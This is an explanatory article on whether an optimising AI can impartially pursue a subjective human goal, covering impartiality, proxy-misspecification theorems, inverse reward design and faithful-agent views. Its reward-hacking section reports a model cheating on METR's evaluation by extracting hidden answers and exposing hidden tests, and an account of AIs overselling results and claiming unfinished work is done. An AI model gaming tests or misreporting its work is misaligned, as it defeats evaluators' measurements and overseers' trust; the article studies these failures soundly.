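# Giving a subjective human goal to an optimising machine, and whether it can pursue that goal impartially

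## What it means for a goal to be subjective and for a machine to be impartial

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems are optimisers, which search for the actions or outcomes that score highest on a given measure, called the objective function. A person may write this measure, or a program may learn it from examples. It is normally meant to capture somebody's goal. Important goals tend to depend on people's wishes, and they tend to be disputed and hard to state exactly. Yet the system applies whatever measure it has to everyone its actions affect. Philosophers disagree about whose goal such a machine should serve and whether it can pursue that goal impartially. So do researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want of them.

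Suppose a town council asks a machine to divide a budget of 100 between the library and the sports ground "for the good of the town". The council is the machine's principal, the body on whose behalf it acts. People from a nearby village who use the sports ground are third parties, because the decision affects them but the machine does not act for them. The councillors chose the goal and a programmer turned it into something a computer can count, each with some idea of what a good town is. The goal therefore still comes from particular people, even though the machine has no personal stake in the decision and so looks like a better judge than any councillor. How serious a problem this is depends on what "subjective" and "impartial" mean, and people switch between several meanings of both words without noticing.

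### Four senses of "subjective" and three of "objective"

| Word | Sense | Case from the town |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Dependent on attitudes: the goal has worth because someone wants or values it | A skate ramp is worth building only because some residents want one |
| Subjective | Personal: the goal refers to its holder | A mother wants the division that gets her own son into a team |
| Subjective | Contested: people who agree on the facts still disagree about the goal | Two councillors accept the same visitor figures and rank reading and sport differently |
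| Subjective | Framed in the holder's own picture of the world | A resident wants the library to stay "the heart of the old town", and only people who see the town as she does can tell which plans would achieve that |
| Objective | A written measure | "Maximise yearly visits to the two buildings" |
| Objective | Free of favouritism | The division would stay the same if two residents exchanged names |
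| Objective | True whatever anyone thinks | The town would be worse without a library even if every resident denied it |

A goal can be subjective in one of these senses but not in another. A resident with no children and bad knees may want the town's teenagers to have somewhere to play, and her goal depends on her attitude without being personal. The two councillors may be arguing over something that has a correct answer, as they would be if moral realism is right (the view that some things are good or right whatever anyone thinks of them). An objective function is objective only in that it is a written measure, and a programmer can write down a partisan goal as exactly as a fair one.

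Much of the confusion in AI research comes from the word "values". Heather Roff (2017), writing on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, described pressing AI researchers on what they meant by "value-aligned AI". They typically answered "the user's values". She objected that they meant a preference in the economist's sense, something valuable from one person's point of view. An objective value would hold regardless of any particular agent's preferences, and a moral realist could name candidates such as life, freedom and privacy, with rights and duties attached to them.

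Roff illustrated the danger with an imaginary assistant, the "BFF app", which maximises its user's values. The app infers that its user is stressed and clears meetings that the user has to attend. When the user wants directions to lunch with a friend, the app calculates that the user needs no more friends and gives a route to somewhere remote. If a user had misanthropic preferences, the app would act on them effectively. The first two failures are mistakes about what the user wants, and better inference would fix them. Only the third case supports her complaint, because the app has inferred its user's preferences correctly and other people are harmed as a result.

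A reader replied under the post that real people, except extreme narcissists, have preferences that include the well-being of others, so a machine with a full model of even one person would not act greedily. That is probably true of most users, but it makes the protection of third parties depend on the user's decency. It also doesn't answer Roff's point that somebody has to choose whose preferences to include. Her evidence is thin, since it consists of a handful of conversations with no count of who gave which answer, and her word "subjective" doesn't distinguish goals that depend on attitudes from goals that are personal. If the town's machine serves the mayor, it serves one person's preference, but that preference may be for something that does the mayor no particular good.

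### Impartial between whom, and in what respect

People who call someone impartial usually don't say toward which group or in what respect. Bernard Gert (2005) argued in the encyclopedia entry *Impartiality* that we can't understand the claim without knowing both. On his definition, a person is impartial toward a group in a given respect exactly when it makes no difference to how she acts in that respect which of the group's members benefit or suffer as a result. For example, a teacher may grade her students' exams impartially but favour the boys when she calls on people in class.

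Gert used baseball umpires to distinguish impartiality from consistency. One umpire widens or narrows the strike zone (the area through which a pitch must pass to count against the batter) every three innings, without regard to which team benefits. He is inconsistent and a bad umpire, but he is impartial between the teams. Two other umpires are consistent and also impartial between the teams, but they call some pitches differently. One likes high-scoring games and is partial toward batters, while the other likes low-scoring games and is partial toward pitchers.

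The town's case closely resembles the umpires'. Suppose that each unit of money brings the library 20 visits a year of two hours each, or the sports ground 30 visits of one hour each, however much the town has already spent. A machine that counts visits will give all 100 units to the sports ground (3,000 visits against 2,000), while one that counts hours will give them all to the library (4,000 hours against 3,000). Neither result would change if two residents exchanged names, so both machines are impartial between individual residents in dividing the budget, but neither is impartial between readers and players. The town therefore learns very little from a bare claim that a machine "is impartial", because any substantive rule will favour one side of some grouping.

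Impartiality in this formal sense is not good in itself, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002, revised 2026) describes a father who promises a family heirloom to one of his two sons, then tosses a coin to decide which of them will have it. The toss is impartial between the sons but wrong, because it ignores the promise.

Gert also held that because impartiality presupposes a group, it makes no sense to speak of an impartial method for picking the group. The town council must therefore decide whether to count children, commuters and the Saturday players from the next village, and it cannot settle that by appealing to impartiality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Amartya Sen calls impartiality "closed" when the exercise stays within a fixed group and "open" when it also gives adequate attention to the viewpoints of outsiders.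 A machine that works from the register of residents can at best be impartial in the closed sense.

Gert also denied that impartial people must agree. Rational people can rank evils such as death, pain and disability differently without favouring anyone. Otherwise, every split decision of the United States Supreme Court would show that at least one justice was partial, assuming they all knew the facts and were of sound mind. So disagreement about a goal doesn't prove that the people who hold it are biased. One councillor may want 60 for the library and another 40, and both may be impartial among the residents.

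Gert's definition suits machines well because it concerns what influences an action and doesn't require a theory of motives. An auditor can test for impartiality by changing who gains and checking whether the output changes.

### Even application and impartial standards

The political philosopher Brian Barry made a different distinction in *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), between impartial conduct and impartial rules. Jon Elster quotes him as saying that first-order impartiality "means not being motivated by private considerations". Second-order impartiality applies to principles and rules. According to Sládeček's *Second-order Impartiality and Public Sphere* (2016), Barry used it to test a society's laws and moral code by asking whether free and equal people could accept them.

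The same act can be partial at one level and impartial at the other. Parents who look after their own children before other people's are partial in their conduct, but everybody may be able to accept a rule that lets every parent do so. Sládeček notes that the same parent has to set this preference aside when judging a contest in which the child competes. In the philosopher Brad Hooker's account, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, officials can apply even a rule that requires partiality, such as parents' duty to care for their own children, either impartially or not. They fail to be impartial when favouritism leads them to depart from the distinctions the rule makes.

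The distinction needs some adjustment for a machine, since a budgeting program has no private life from which private considerations could come. For a program, impartial conduct is reduced to even application, which means using the same rule on everyone, whatever the rule favours. An impartial standard is a rule that does not itself favour some of the people it covers without a reason they could accept. Software is good at even application, at least where the programmer has written the rule out in full, because it can apply one formula to ten thousand residents without fatigue or family ties affecting the result.

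But people and machines can apply a bad rule evenly too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a racist who sincerely believes that the well-being of one race matters more than that of others, and who thinks that everyone, including the disadvantaged, ought to agree. He makes no exceptions and judges himself by the same standard as others. If the council told its machine to ignore every family that arrived in the last ten years, the machine could carry out the instruction without error, and the newcomers could object only to the rule itself.

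### Personal and impersonal goals

A goal can also favour someone by mentioning its holder. Thomas Nagel discussed such goals in his 1979 Tanner Lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity*. He had earlier called the reasons behind them "subjective" and the contrasting reasons "objective", but then adopted Derek Parfit's terms "agent-relative" and "agent-neutral", partly because he needed the older words for something else. A reason is agent-relative if its general form essentially refers to the person who has it. "Personal" and "impersonal" are plainer words for the same contrast.

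The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the contrast a logical form. Let p stand for any person and A for any action:

- Impersonal: for all p and A, if A will make someone happy, then p has reason to promote A.
- Personal: for all p and A, if A will make p's friend happy, then p has reason to promote A.

The personal principle gives different people different aims because the letter p occurs inside its "if" clause, while the impersonal principle has no p there and gives everybody the same aim. Both principles are general. If every parent in the town has reason to want their own child on the team and only one place is left, the same principle brings them into conflict. Nagel stressed that reasons of both kinds are objective in one respect, because an outsider can understand them, so "personal" does not mean arbitrary or private.

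Nagel then asked which personal reasons have an impersonal counterpart. If he has a bad headache, anyone has a reason to want it to stop. If he badly wants to become a first-rate pianist, he has a reason to practise, perhaps an equally strong one, but other people have little or no reason to care whether he succeeds. Nagel's rough explanation is that a headache is bad whatever the sufferer's values are, while an ambition that someone has adopted has value only from within that person's aims. He concluded that satisfying preferences as such has no general impersonal value. Some aims are even harder to share. He did not think marathon runners irrational, but he could understand their reasons only from inside a system of values alien to him. This is close to the sense of "subjective" in which a goal belongs to its holder's own picture of the world.

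This matters for any machine that counts each thing someone wants as a unit of good. If Nagel is right, a resident's strong wish to become a striker gives the resident a reason to train but gives the town almost no reason to pay for the training. He qualified this in two ways. The pain of a frustrated wish counts impersonally, as other pain does. So do health, physical comfort, and the freedom and means to lead one's own life, which anyone can value without sharing a person's aims. A library and a sports ground fit that description fairly well, so the council could fund both as opportunities without judging anyone's ambitions. But his case rests on the reader's response to the headache and the piano, and Nagel admitted that he found the difference easier to believe in than to explain. The argument will not persuade a reader who thinks that satisfying anyone's wants is good in itself.

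### What a machine can plainly do, and the question left over

A machine can impartially pursue goals that are subjective in several senses. Some goals are contested, but a football referee can enforce an offside rule that half the crowd thinks is stupid without regard to which team gains. Other goals concern people's attitudes, and an official can count votes evenly even though votes only express attitudes. Goals can also be personal. A machine could serve hundreds of families' partial wishes by one rule if it gave each family a free place at the sports ground for a child of the family's choosing. Goals framed in the holder's own picture of the world are less straightforward, because a programmer must first translate a phrase like "the heart of the old town" into something a machine can measure. The result is likely to be a proxy, a measure that matches the goal only in part.

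In each of these cases the rule was already in place. The hard question is whether a goal that rests on attitudes can itself be an impartial standard. Attitudes belong to particular people, so somebody must decide whose attitudes count in the town's measure and how much, and every choice suits some residents better than others. The council could ask the residents how to do the weighing, but their answers would also be attitudes that someone had to weigh. Roff suspected a similar regress in any attempt to move from the user's values to the community's.

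The regress may not make impartiality impossible. An impartial standard needs a reason that those it disfavours could accept, even if it does not please everyone equally, and people can sometimes accept a reason without sharing the attitude that prompted it. Christine Korsgaard, in a reply to Nagel, rejected the choice between subjective and objective values, arguing that values are intersubjective and depend on the structure of relations between persons. If she is right, a standard could rest on what people can justify to one another, rather than on one person's wish or a fact independent of everyone.

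Writers on the subject have given five main answers. The first is that the machine should pursue its user's goal and leave the protection of everyone else to law and other institutions. The second is that it should combine everybody's preferences into a single score, counting them on equal terms. The third is that it should follow rules that people with different goals could each accept, even if nobody would have chosen those rules alone. The fourth, which moral realists can give, is that it should aim at moral truth, as far as anyone can discover it, even where people want something else. The fifth suits subjectivism, the view that what is good or right ultimately depends on someone's attitudes. It treats impartiality as one more value that people hold, so a machine should be impartial to the extent that they care about its being so.

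## How a written objective departs from the goal behind it

Whichever of these answers the council accepts, somebody still has to turn the goal into an objective function that a computer can evaluate. A machine that serves its user needs a measure of what the user wants, and one that combines everybody's preferences needs such a measure for each person. Agreed rules have to be written so that a program can check them. Even a moral realist who knew exactly what makes a town good would have to express it in numbers. Any difference between the goal people have and the objective function they give the machine is a specification error. All five views are open to such errors because they concern only which goal to choose.

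The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a machine that plays a war game whose rules for victory don't match what the country wants. The machine might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, explained why the damage can be so large. When an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. A forum post, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, objects that this isn't obviously true, since it might not happen where the variables need only take ordinary values. Russell claimed only that it happens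 "often", and it takes a more exact model to show when.

Writing down the whole goal is hard. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the designers of AI systems to people who draft contracts. Both have to express an intended result in an enforceable form (a reward function or a set of clauses), and both leave out a good deal of it. Contracts have gaps because drafters make mistakes, courts can't enforce every term, and thinking through every contingency costs too much. Reward functions have gaps because designers also make mistakes, some of what they value is hard to measure, and their time is expensive.

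### A measure that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a model of the gap. It has five parts:

1. The state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, one for each thing the principal cares about. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
2. The principal has a utility function U, which gives each state a value and rises with every attribute.
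3. Resources are limited. A cost function C also rises with every attribute, and a state is feasible only if C is zero or less, so that beyond some point more of one thing means less of another.
4. The principal gives the machine a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J is smaller than L. The proxy rises with each attribute it mentions.
5. The machine moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can go.

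Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one were higher, the machine could lower it slightly, spend the saved resources on an attribute the objective includes, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

They illustrated the model with a service that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four numbers may add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The best state has 5 of each attribute, a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, the machine ends with about 7.1 each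 of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, a total of about 14. In their simulation, which began with high diversity and well-being, true utility first rose, then levelled off and fell. Every other choice of two attributes also ended in a net loss.

The second theorem states when optimisation is certain to do harm. Under two conditions, the machine will eventually take the principal below any level of utility one cares to name, whichever attributes the proxy mentions:

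- For every level u, the states that satisfy the cost limit and are worth at least u form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded. Anyone who goes far enough in any direction either runs out of resources or falls below u. (This condition ignores the floors.)
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

The proof resembles the first one. Compactness guarantees that, among all the states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the machine can still raise the score by taking a little from an omitted attribute and adding to one the proxy includes. Any state with a higher score is worth less than u, so a machine that fully maximises the score must end up in such a state. The compactness condition tends to hold when each attribute brings less and less benefit for its cost as it grows.

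The town example shows why some such condition is necessary. Suppose the council's real goal is to maximise 2a + b, where a is the level of service at the library and b the level at the sports ground, and that each unit of money buys one unit of service, so that a + b is at most 100. A machine that counts only b spends everything on the sports ground, which is worth 100 to the council when it could have had 200. A machine that counts only a also leaves something out, but it does no harm, because spending everything on the library maximises 2a + b.

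In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth argued that the compactness condition is too weak, because it doesn't show that utility will fall, only that it would if some feature's lower limit were low enough. He gave a case with two features, x and y, neither of which can go below zero, where true utility is x + y and the cost limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. A machine that maximises x alone ends at about (4.25, 0), where utility is about 4.25. If the world began at (3, 3), utility has fallen from 6. If it began at (2, 2), utility has risen slightly from 4, because the machine couldn't push y below zero.

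Neth also considers the condition too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. A proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

The more useful of Neth's proposed replacements is "Actual Balance". It requires that some omitted feature is above its floor today and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's state. Together with the first theorem, this implies that maximising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than if they had done nothing. If the town now splits its budget equally, the result is worth 150, while any plan that gives the library nothing is worth at most 100. Actual Balance therefore holds for a proxy that ignores the library.

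This condition also suits subjective goals because it needs only a ranking of outcomes from better to worse, even an incomplete one. Nobody has to believe that the good of the town can be measured in exact units. Neth conceded that the result concerns the long run and doesn't show how soon the harm arrives. He also set aside the question of how to weigh one person's well-being against another's, which matters a great deal here. If the features are the well-being of different people, a "true" utility function assumes that somebody has already settled that question.

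### A measure that counts everything with the wrong weights

Neth pointed out that a proxy could include every feature and still be too simple, as when someone who doesn't know how much two things matter gives them equal weight. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines proxies of this kind. In its model, training guarantees that the machine's objective includes every attribute people care about, and that more of any attribute always raises the machine's score. The objective can differ from people's preferences only in how it trades one attribute off against another.

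Their result depends on the efficient frontier, the set of feasible states where increasing any attribute requires reducing another. If the feasible states are bounded, some such proxy will drive human value to a given level or below if and only if at least one state on the frontier has a value that low. Here, "drive" means that the expected value to humans ends at or below that level as optimising power grows without limit, whatever the starting point or optimisation method.

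A measure that rises with every attribute always has its maximum on the frontier, because from any other point the machine could increase one attribute without reducing another. So the result can't be worse for people than the worst frontier point. But any feasible state with more of one attribute than a frontier point has less of another. This means that for any frontier point, however bad it is for people, one can construct such a measure with its only feasible maximum there.

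Suppose the programmer swaps the council's weights, so the machine is given a + 2b when the true value is 2a + b. With a + b at most 100, each unit spent on the sports ground scores 2 and each unit spent on the library scores 1. The machine therefore picks (0, 100), which is worth 100 to the council, when (100, 0) would have been worth 200. The library gets nothing, just as it would have if the measure had left it out.

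Now suppose that returns diminish, so that the service at each building is ten times the square root of the money spent on it. The same budget then limits a² + b² to at most 100². The machine with the swapped weights picks about (45, 89), spending 20 units of money on the library and 80 on the sports ground. The reverse split would best serve the council's goal. The town still gets about 179 of a possible 224, or 80 per cent, whereas it got half on the straight budget line.

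| Measure given to the machine | Result if a + b ≤ 100 | True value | Result if a² + b² ≤ 100² | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b (the real goal) | (100, 0) | 200 | (89, 45) | 224 |
| 1.1a + b | (100, 0) | 200 | (74, 67) | 215 |
| a + 1.1b | (0, 100) | 100 | (67, 74) | 209 |
| a + 2b | (0, 100) | 100 | (45, 89) | 179 |
| a + 100b | (0, 100) | 100 | (1, 100) | 102 |

On the straight line, the result depends only on which weight is larger. A programmer who writes 1.1a + b has the weights badly wrong but loses nothing, while one who writes a + 1.1b loses half the value. On the curve, the same two errors lose 9 and 15 points, and the loss grows gradually as the weights get worse. The theorem gives the same worst case for both towns, because in both the worst frontier point is (0, 100), worth 100, but on the curve it takes a larger error to get near that point. Wrong weights do harm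 only when the things being weighed compete. If the two buildings had separate funds of 50 each, with no way to move money between them, the frontier would be the single point (50, 50), and every measure that rises with both would pick it.

Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant whose AI system is meant to promote both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. A measure that rises with both can still be highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody. The guarantee that the machine stays on the frontier has some value because it rules out pure waste. Human value could reach its lowest feasible level only if the frontier contained a state that was neither better on every count nor worse on every count than any other state, and Cross and colleagues consider such cases unnatural.

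A proxy can also fail by rewarding something that people want only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can collect a large reward at its real goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the designers attach one-twentieth of that reward to an intermediate step, the agent earns a higher average reward by staying at that step forever. The council would make this mistake if it gave the machine a few points each month for money held in the building fund, and the machine kept the money there instead of building anything.

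In the town, readers lose most or all of their money to players when the weights are swapped, even though the formula names no resident and the machine applies it evenly to everyone. Neth compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources, where the omitted features are the people the proxy doesn't represent. The comparison is almost literal here, and poor proxies have also harmed particular groups in real systems. A specification error therefore usually shifts resources toward the people whose benefits the measure happens to count, rather than affecting everyone alike.

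Whether this is an error depends on whose goal one starts from. A footballer who thinks the council has always undervalued sport would call a + 2b a correction. The theorems cannot settle that dispute, because the human value function is one of their premises.

### Whether training produces such measures

As Cross and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems prove that bad proxies exist, but not that anybody will end up with one. Estimating that chance would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce, which their model doesn't include. There is some evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, but a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, so we can't yet use this evidence to calculate the chance.

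Another part of their paper proves that a disastrous proxy can exist, but gives the least reason to expect one in practice. There, the machine's measure may differ from human value by more than a small tolerance only in a tiny share of cases. However strict the requirement, some proxy satisfies it and still leads to the worst possible outcome. They construct one by adding a thin spike to the true value function at the worst state, and they concede that this isn't a particularly natural thing for training to produce. Swapped or distorted weights are much more plausible, since a programmer can produce them with a single slip. The result about weights therefore seems more worrying, even though the losses it allows are usually smaller.

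Goodhart's law is the empirical pattern, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Neth gives the example of a university department that rewards the number of publications. Research improves at first, but then the department's members publish many variations on the same paper. He also cites 2023 experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues, in which training against a simplified model of what people want improved results at first and then made them worse, as the theory describes.

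AI researchers usually call exploiting a measure "reward hacking". *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) defines it as pursuing an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly but isn't the intended behaviour. Training reinforces whatever scores well, and most of the scores are proxies, such as user ratings for helpful conversation and passing automated tests for working code.

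In June, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software setup.

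The estimate depends almost entirely on how one scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Passing the tests was supposed to show that the model had solved the task, and the time horizon was supposed to show how capable the model is. Both proxies failed here. To repair either one, METR had to judge which strategies the task was meant to allow, because the tests didn't specify them.

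METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It also says that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, though METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result. The episode is good evidence that a capable system will find gaps in a carefully built measure. But it provides little evidence about what the model is ultimately aiming at, and it is far less serious than the disasters in the theorems.

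*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post on Redwood Research's blog, describes something similar in everyday work. In the author's experience, current systems oversell their results, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This is one person's account and not a count, but it fits the theory, since on hard tasks the available checks tend to cover least of what the user wanted.

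### Treating the written measure as evidence

One remedy is for the machine to take its instructions less literally. Designers write a reward function with particular situations in mind and check that it gives good results in them, but the machine may then meet a situation that nobody considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes that the machine treat the written function as evidence of what the designers want, and interpret it in light of the situations they wrote it for.

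The method uses Bayes' rule. For each possible true goal, the machine works out

P(true goal | written measure) ∝ P(written measure | true goal) × P(true goal).

The last term is the prior, which is how plausible the goal was before anyone wrote the measure. The term before it is high if following the written measure in the original setting would have produced good results by that goal. Together they give a probability distribution over possible goals, and the machine plans cautiously given that uncertainty.

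Suppose that the councillors wrote a + 2b in a year when the library had guaranteed funding, so the formula only had to distinguish good plans for the sports ground from bad ones. Any weight on a would have worked equally well that year, so the weight they chose is poor evidence of how much they value the library. If the guarantee later lapses, a machine that maximises the formula as written moves all the library's money to the sports ground. A machine that uses inverse reward design might assign equal probability to a + 2b and 2a + b. If it then picks the plan with the best worst case, it splits the money 50–50, which scores 150 under either formula. The literal plan scores 200 under a + 2b but 100 under 2a + b.

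The inference alone would not have saved the library. If the machine had maximised the average of the two goals, every division would have scored 150, so it could have closed the library without lowering its score. The machine's caution protected the library, but it also led to a lower score than the 200 that the council's real goal would have given.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their approximate versions of the method can help reduce side effects and reward hacking. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a further step, in which the system asks the user about the situations where it is most uncertain. That would help the town too, although it gives part of the work of specifying the goal back to the people who found it hard. Machines can also try to learn goals from how people behave, but this raises other difficulties.

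*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) sets out demanding assumptions. The machine must know which measures the designer was choosing among, it must have a prior over true goals, and the written measure must work approximately well in the original setting. The last assumption is false if the programmer swapped the weights in a year when both buildings were competing for money. The machine would then take the mistake as strong evidence that the council prefers sport. It also wouldn't protect anything that nobody included among the possible goals, such as the library's value as a warm place to sit.

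The method also assumes a designer who knows the true goal implicitly, and a contested goal may have no such designer. For example, one councillor might care only about the sports ground and want to maximise b, while another values the two buildings equally and wants to maximise a + b. If they compromise by adding their measures, they get a + 2b. A machine that tries to infer the goal behind this formula is looking for one that neither councillor holds. It could still treat the sum as the council's goal, but that assumes a particular way of combining people's preferences, which inverse reward design does not justify.

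### Limiting how hard the machine optimises

Another remedy is to have the machine pursue the flawed measure less thoroughly. Jessica Taylor proposed one such design, the quantilizer, in 2016. As Cross and colleagues describe it, a quantilizer selects an action from the top share q of all actions, rather than simply taking the highest-scoring one. They see such designs as a possible way forward, because their theorems concern what happens as optimising power grows without limit. The theorems give a reason to look for limits on that power, but they don't prove that any particular limit is safe.

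How much a quantilizer helps depends on the kind of error. It works well against a spike, where the measure is badly wrong about a rare case and roughly right elsewhere. Suppose a machine ranks 1,000 plans, and one that would be a disaster falsely gets the highest score. A maximiser will certainly choose it, while a quantilizer that picks at random from the top tenth has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing it.

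Choosing at random among highly ranked plans helps much less when the weights are wrong. If the town's machine has the measure a + 2b and picks at random from the top tenth of possible divisions of the budget, it gives the library between 0 and 10, and the average result is worth 105 instead of 100. Picking from the top half raises the average only to 125. Nearly every highly ranked plan is bad for the same reason, and choosing among them at random can't correct that. With the correct measure, random choice loses little, since plans in the top tenth are worth 195 on average, against 200 for the best plan.

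The starting list matters as well. If it contained only divisions like those the town had adopted in the past, with between 40 and 60 for the library, the top tenth would be worth about 141 even with the swapped weights. The old budgets, including any bias they had toward one group or another, would then mostly determine the result.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered limiting the machine's effects instead. If the machine must leave every omitted attribute unchanged, and the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly, any gain in the score is also a gain in true utility. They also showed that people can keep improving the outcome by revising the proxy as the world changes, provided that the machine wastes nothing and doesn't move faster than they can react. Neth replied that people would have to measure the omitted attributes to hold them constant or to know which ones to add next,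 but they use proxies because they can't measure everything they value.

Neth suggests a less demanding approach, which is to run the machine on the best available proxy, stop when things get worse, and try again with a better one. This requires only a sense of whether things are improving and a machine that lets people switch it off. But Neth admits that harm can appear late or have other causes, and progress is even harder to judge when people disagree about the goal. If a town's machine is moving money from the library to the sports ground, for example, the players may sincerely report that things are improving.

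## The view that the machine should serve the goals of its user

If a town can't agree on what counts as an improvement, it can let each machine serve its own user instead of the town as a whole. On this view, the machines don't need to be impartial, and people would settle their conflicts as they do now, through law, markets and politics. For example, the sports club's machine would draft the club's bid for the budget, the library's machine would draft a rival bid, and the council would choose between them.

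### The case for a faithful agent

The moral argument is that people have a right to choose their own ends. A resident who wants help campaigning for a skate ramp has already decided that the town needs one. If the machine first judges whether she is right, its designers' opinions replace hers on a matter that is hers to decide, and she has no vote over the designers. OpenAI makes a similar argument in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Its mission is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If it trained them to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be deciding moral questions of every kind. For example, if a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI wants the model to write it, and counts dwelling on the need for an ethical justification as a violation.

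The practical argument is that a faithful agent is easier to specify and check than a just one. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the idea of "intent alignment" in 2018. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, quote his definition, which counts a system as aligned with its operator, H, when it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". A system that tries to help but makes a mistake still satisfies this definition. The definition also requires no theory of what makes a town good. The designers need a way to find out what H wants, and they can usually ask her. She can also say whether she got it, whereas nobody has a comparable test for whether a decision was just.

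Korinek and Balwit divide the task of serving a user into three steps: the user works out her goals, she conveys them to the system, and the system turns them into suitable actions. Each step can go wrong. A machine that served society would face the same three difficulties, and somebody would also have to decide what society wants. Serving one person is therefore easier, but it is still hard, partly because she can't easily check work that is very long or too technical for her.

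The law already has a model for this kind of agent in the fiduciary, such as a trustee or lawyer, who must put another person's interests ahead of their own. Fiduciaries must also avoid conflicts of interest, keep confidences and take proper care. A defence lawyer isn't expected to be impartial between her client and the prosecution. Any impartiality in the trial comes from the judge, the rules of evidence and the presence of a lawyer on each side. In Barry's terms, the lawyer's conduct is partial, but she acts under a rule that everyone could accept. That justification is much weaker if only one side has a lawyer.

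The fiduciary model also differs from Christiano's definition because a trustee serves the beneficiary's interests and may have to refuse what the beneficiary asks for, such as gambling with the fund. A machine that met this standard would have to judge what is good for its user, and so do some of the judging of ends that the moral argument rejects.

### Costs to third parties

Korinek and Balwit call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of the effects on other people. They call it socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The difference between the two is externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who haven't agreed to them.

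In one example, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on regardless, even an identical program would be doing what he wants, and only social alignment would have failed.

Suppose the sports club's machine can book the town's ground for every summer evening. The booking is worth 30 to the club, but players from the next village would lose 50. A directly aligned machine makes the booking, while a socially aligned one doesn't. If the villagers lost only 10, both machines would make it, because social alignment requires counting losses to others but not eliminating them. Now suppose the council charges the club 50 for the booking. The club no longer wants it, so its directly aligned machine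 leaves the evenings free while considering only the club's interests.

Holders of this view expect impartiality to come from arrangements like that charge. The charge works if the council knows what the villagers lose and can collect the money. Korinek and Balwit describe two ways such arrangements can fail. Operators may violate existing norms, or a new capability may cause a harm that no norm yet covers. The charge is also a written proxy for the villagers' loss, so specification errors can occur in the law too. A machine that searches hard for whatever benefits the club may find a booking that the charge doesn't cover, such as one in a member's own name.

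Korinek and Balwit accept that society often has no settled preference, and for social alignment they require only that a system's choices don't contradict the rankings on which people generally agree. A machine that served its user under a short list of prohibitions might meet that standard. They also warn that well-meaning operators who act for society on their own judgement become dictators if they are wrong about what society prefers. This supports the case for faithful agents, since a machine built to do good could make the same mistake for everyone at once.

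### How loyal current agents are

A faithful agent has to deal with people it doesn't work for, and they may try to take advantage of it. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, built PrincipalBench to test this. In each of its 75 items, a principal briefs an AI agent, which then talks to a counterparty, played by another language model, whose interests may conflict with the principal's.

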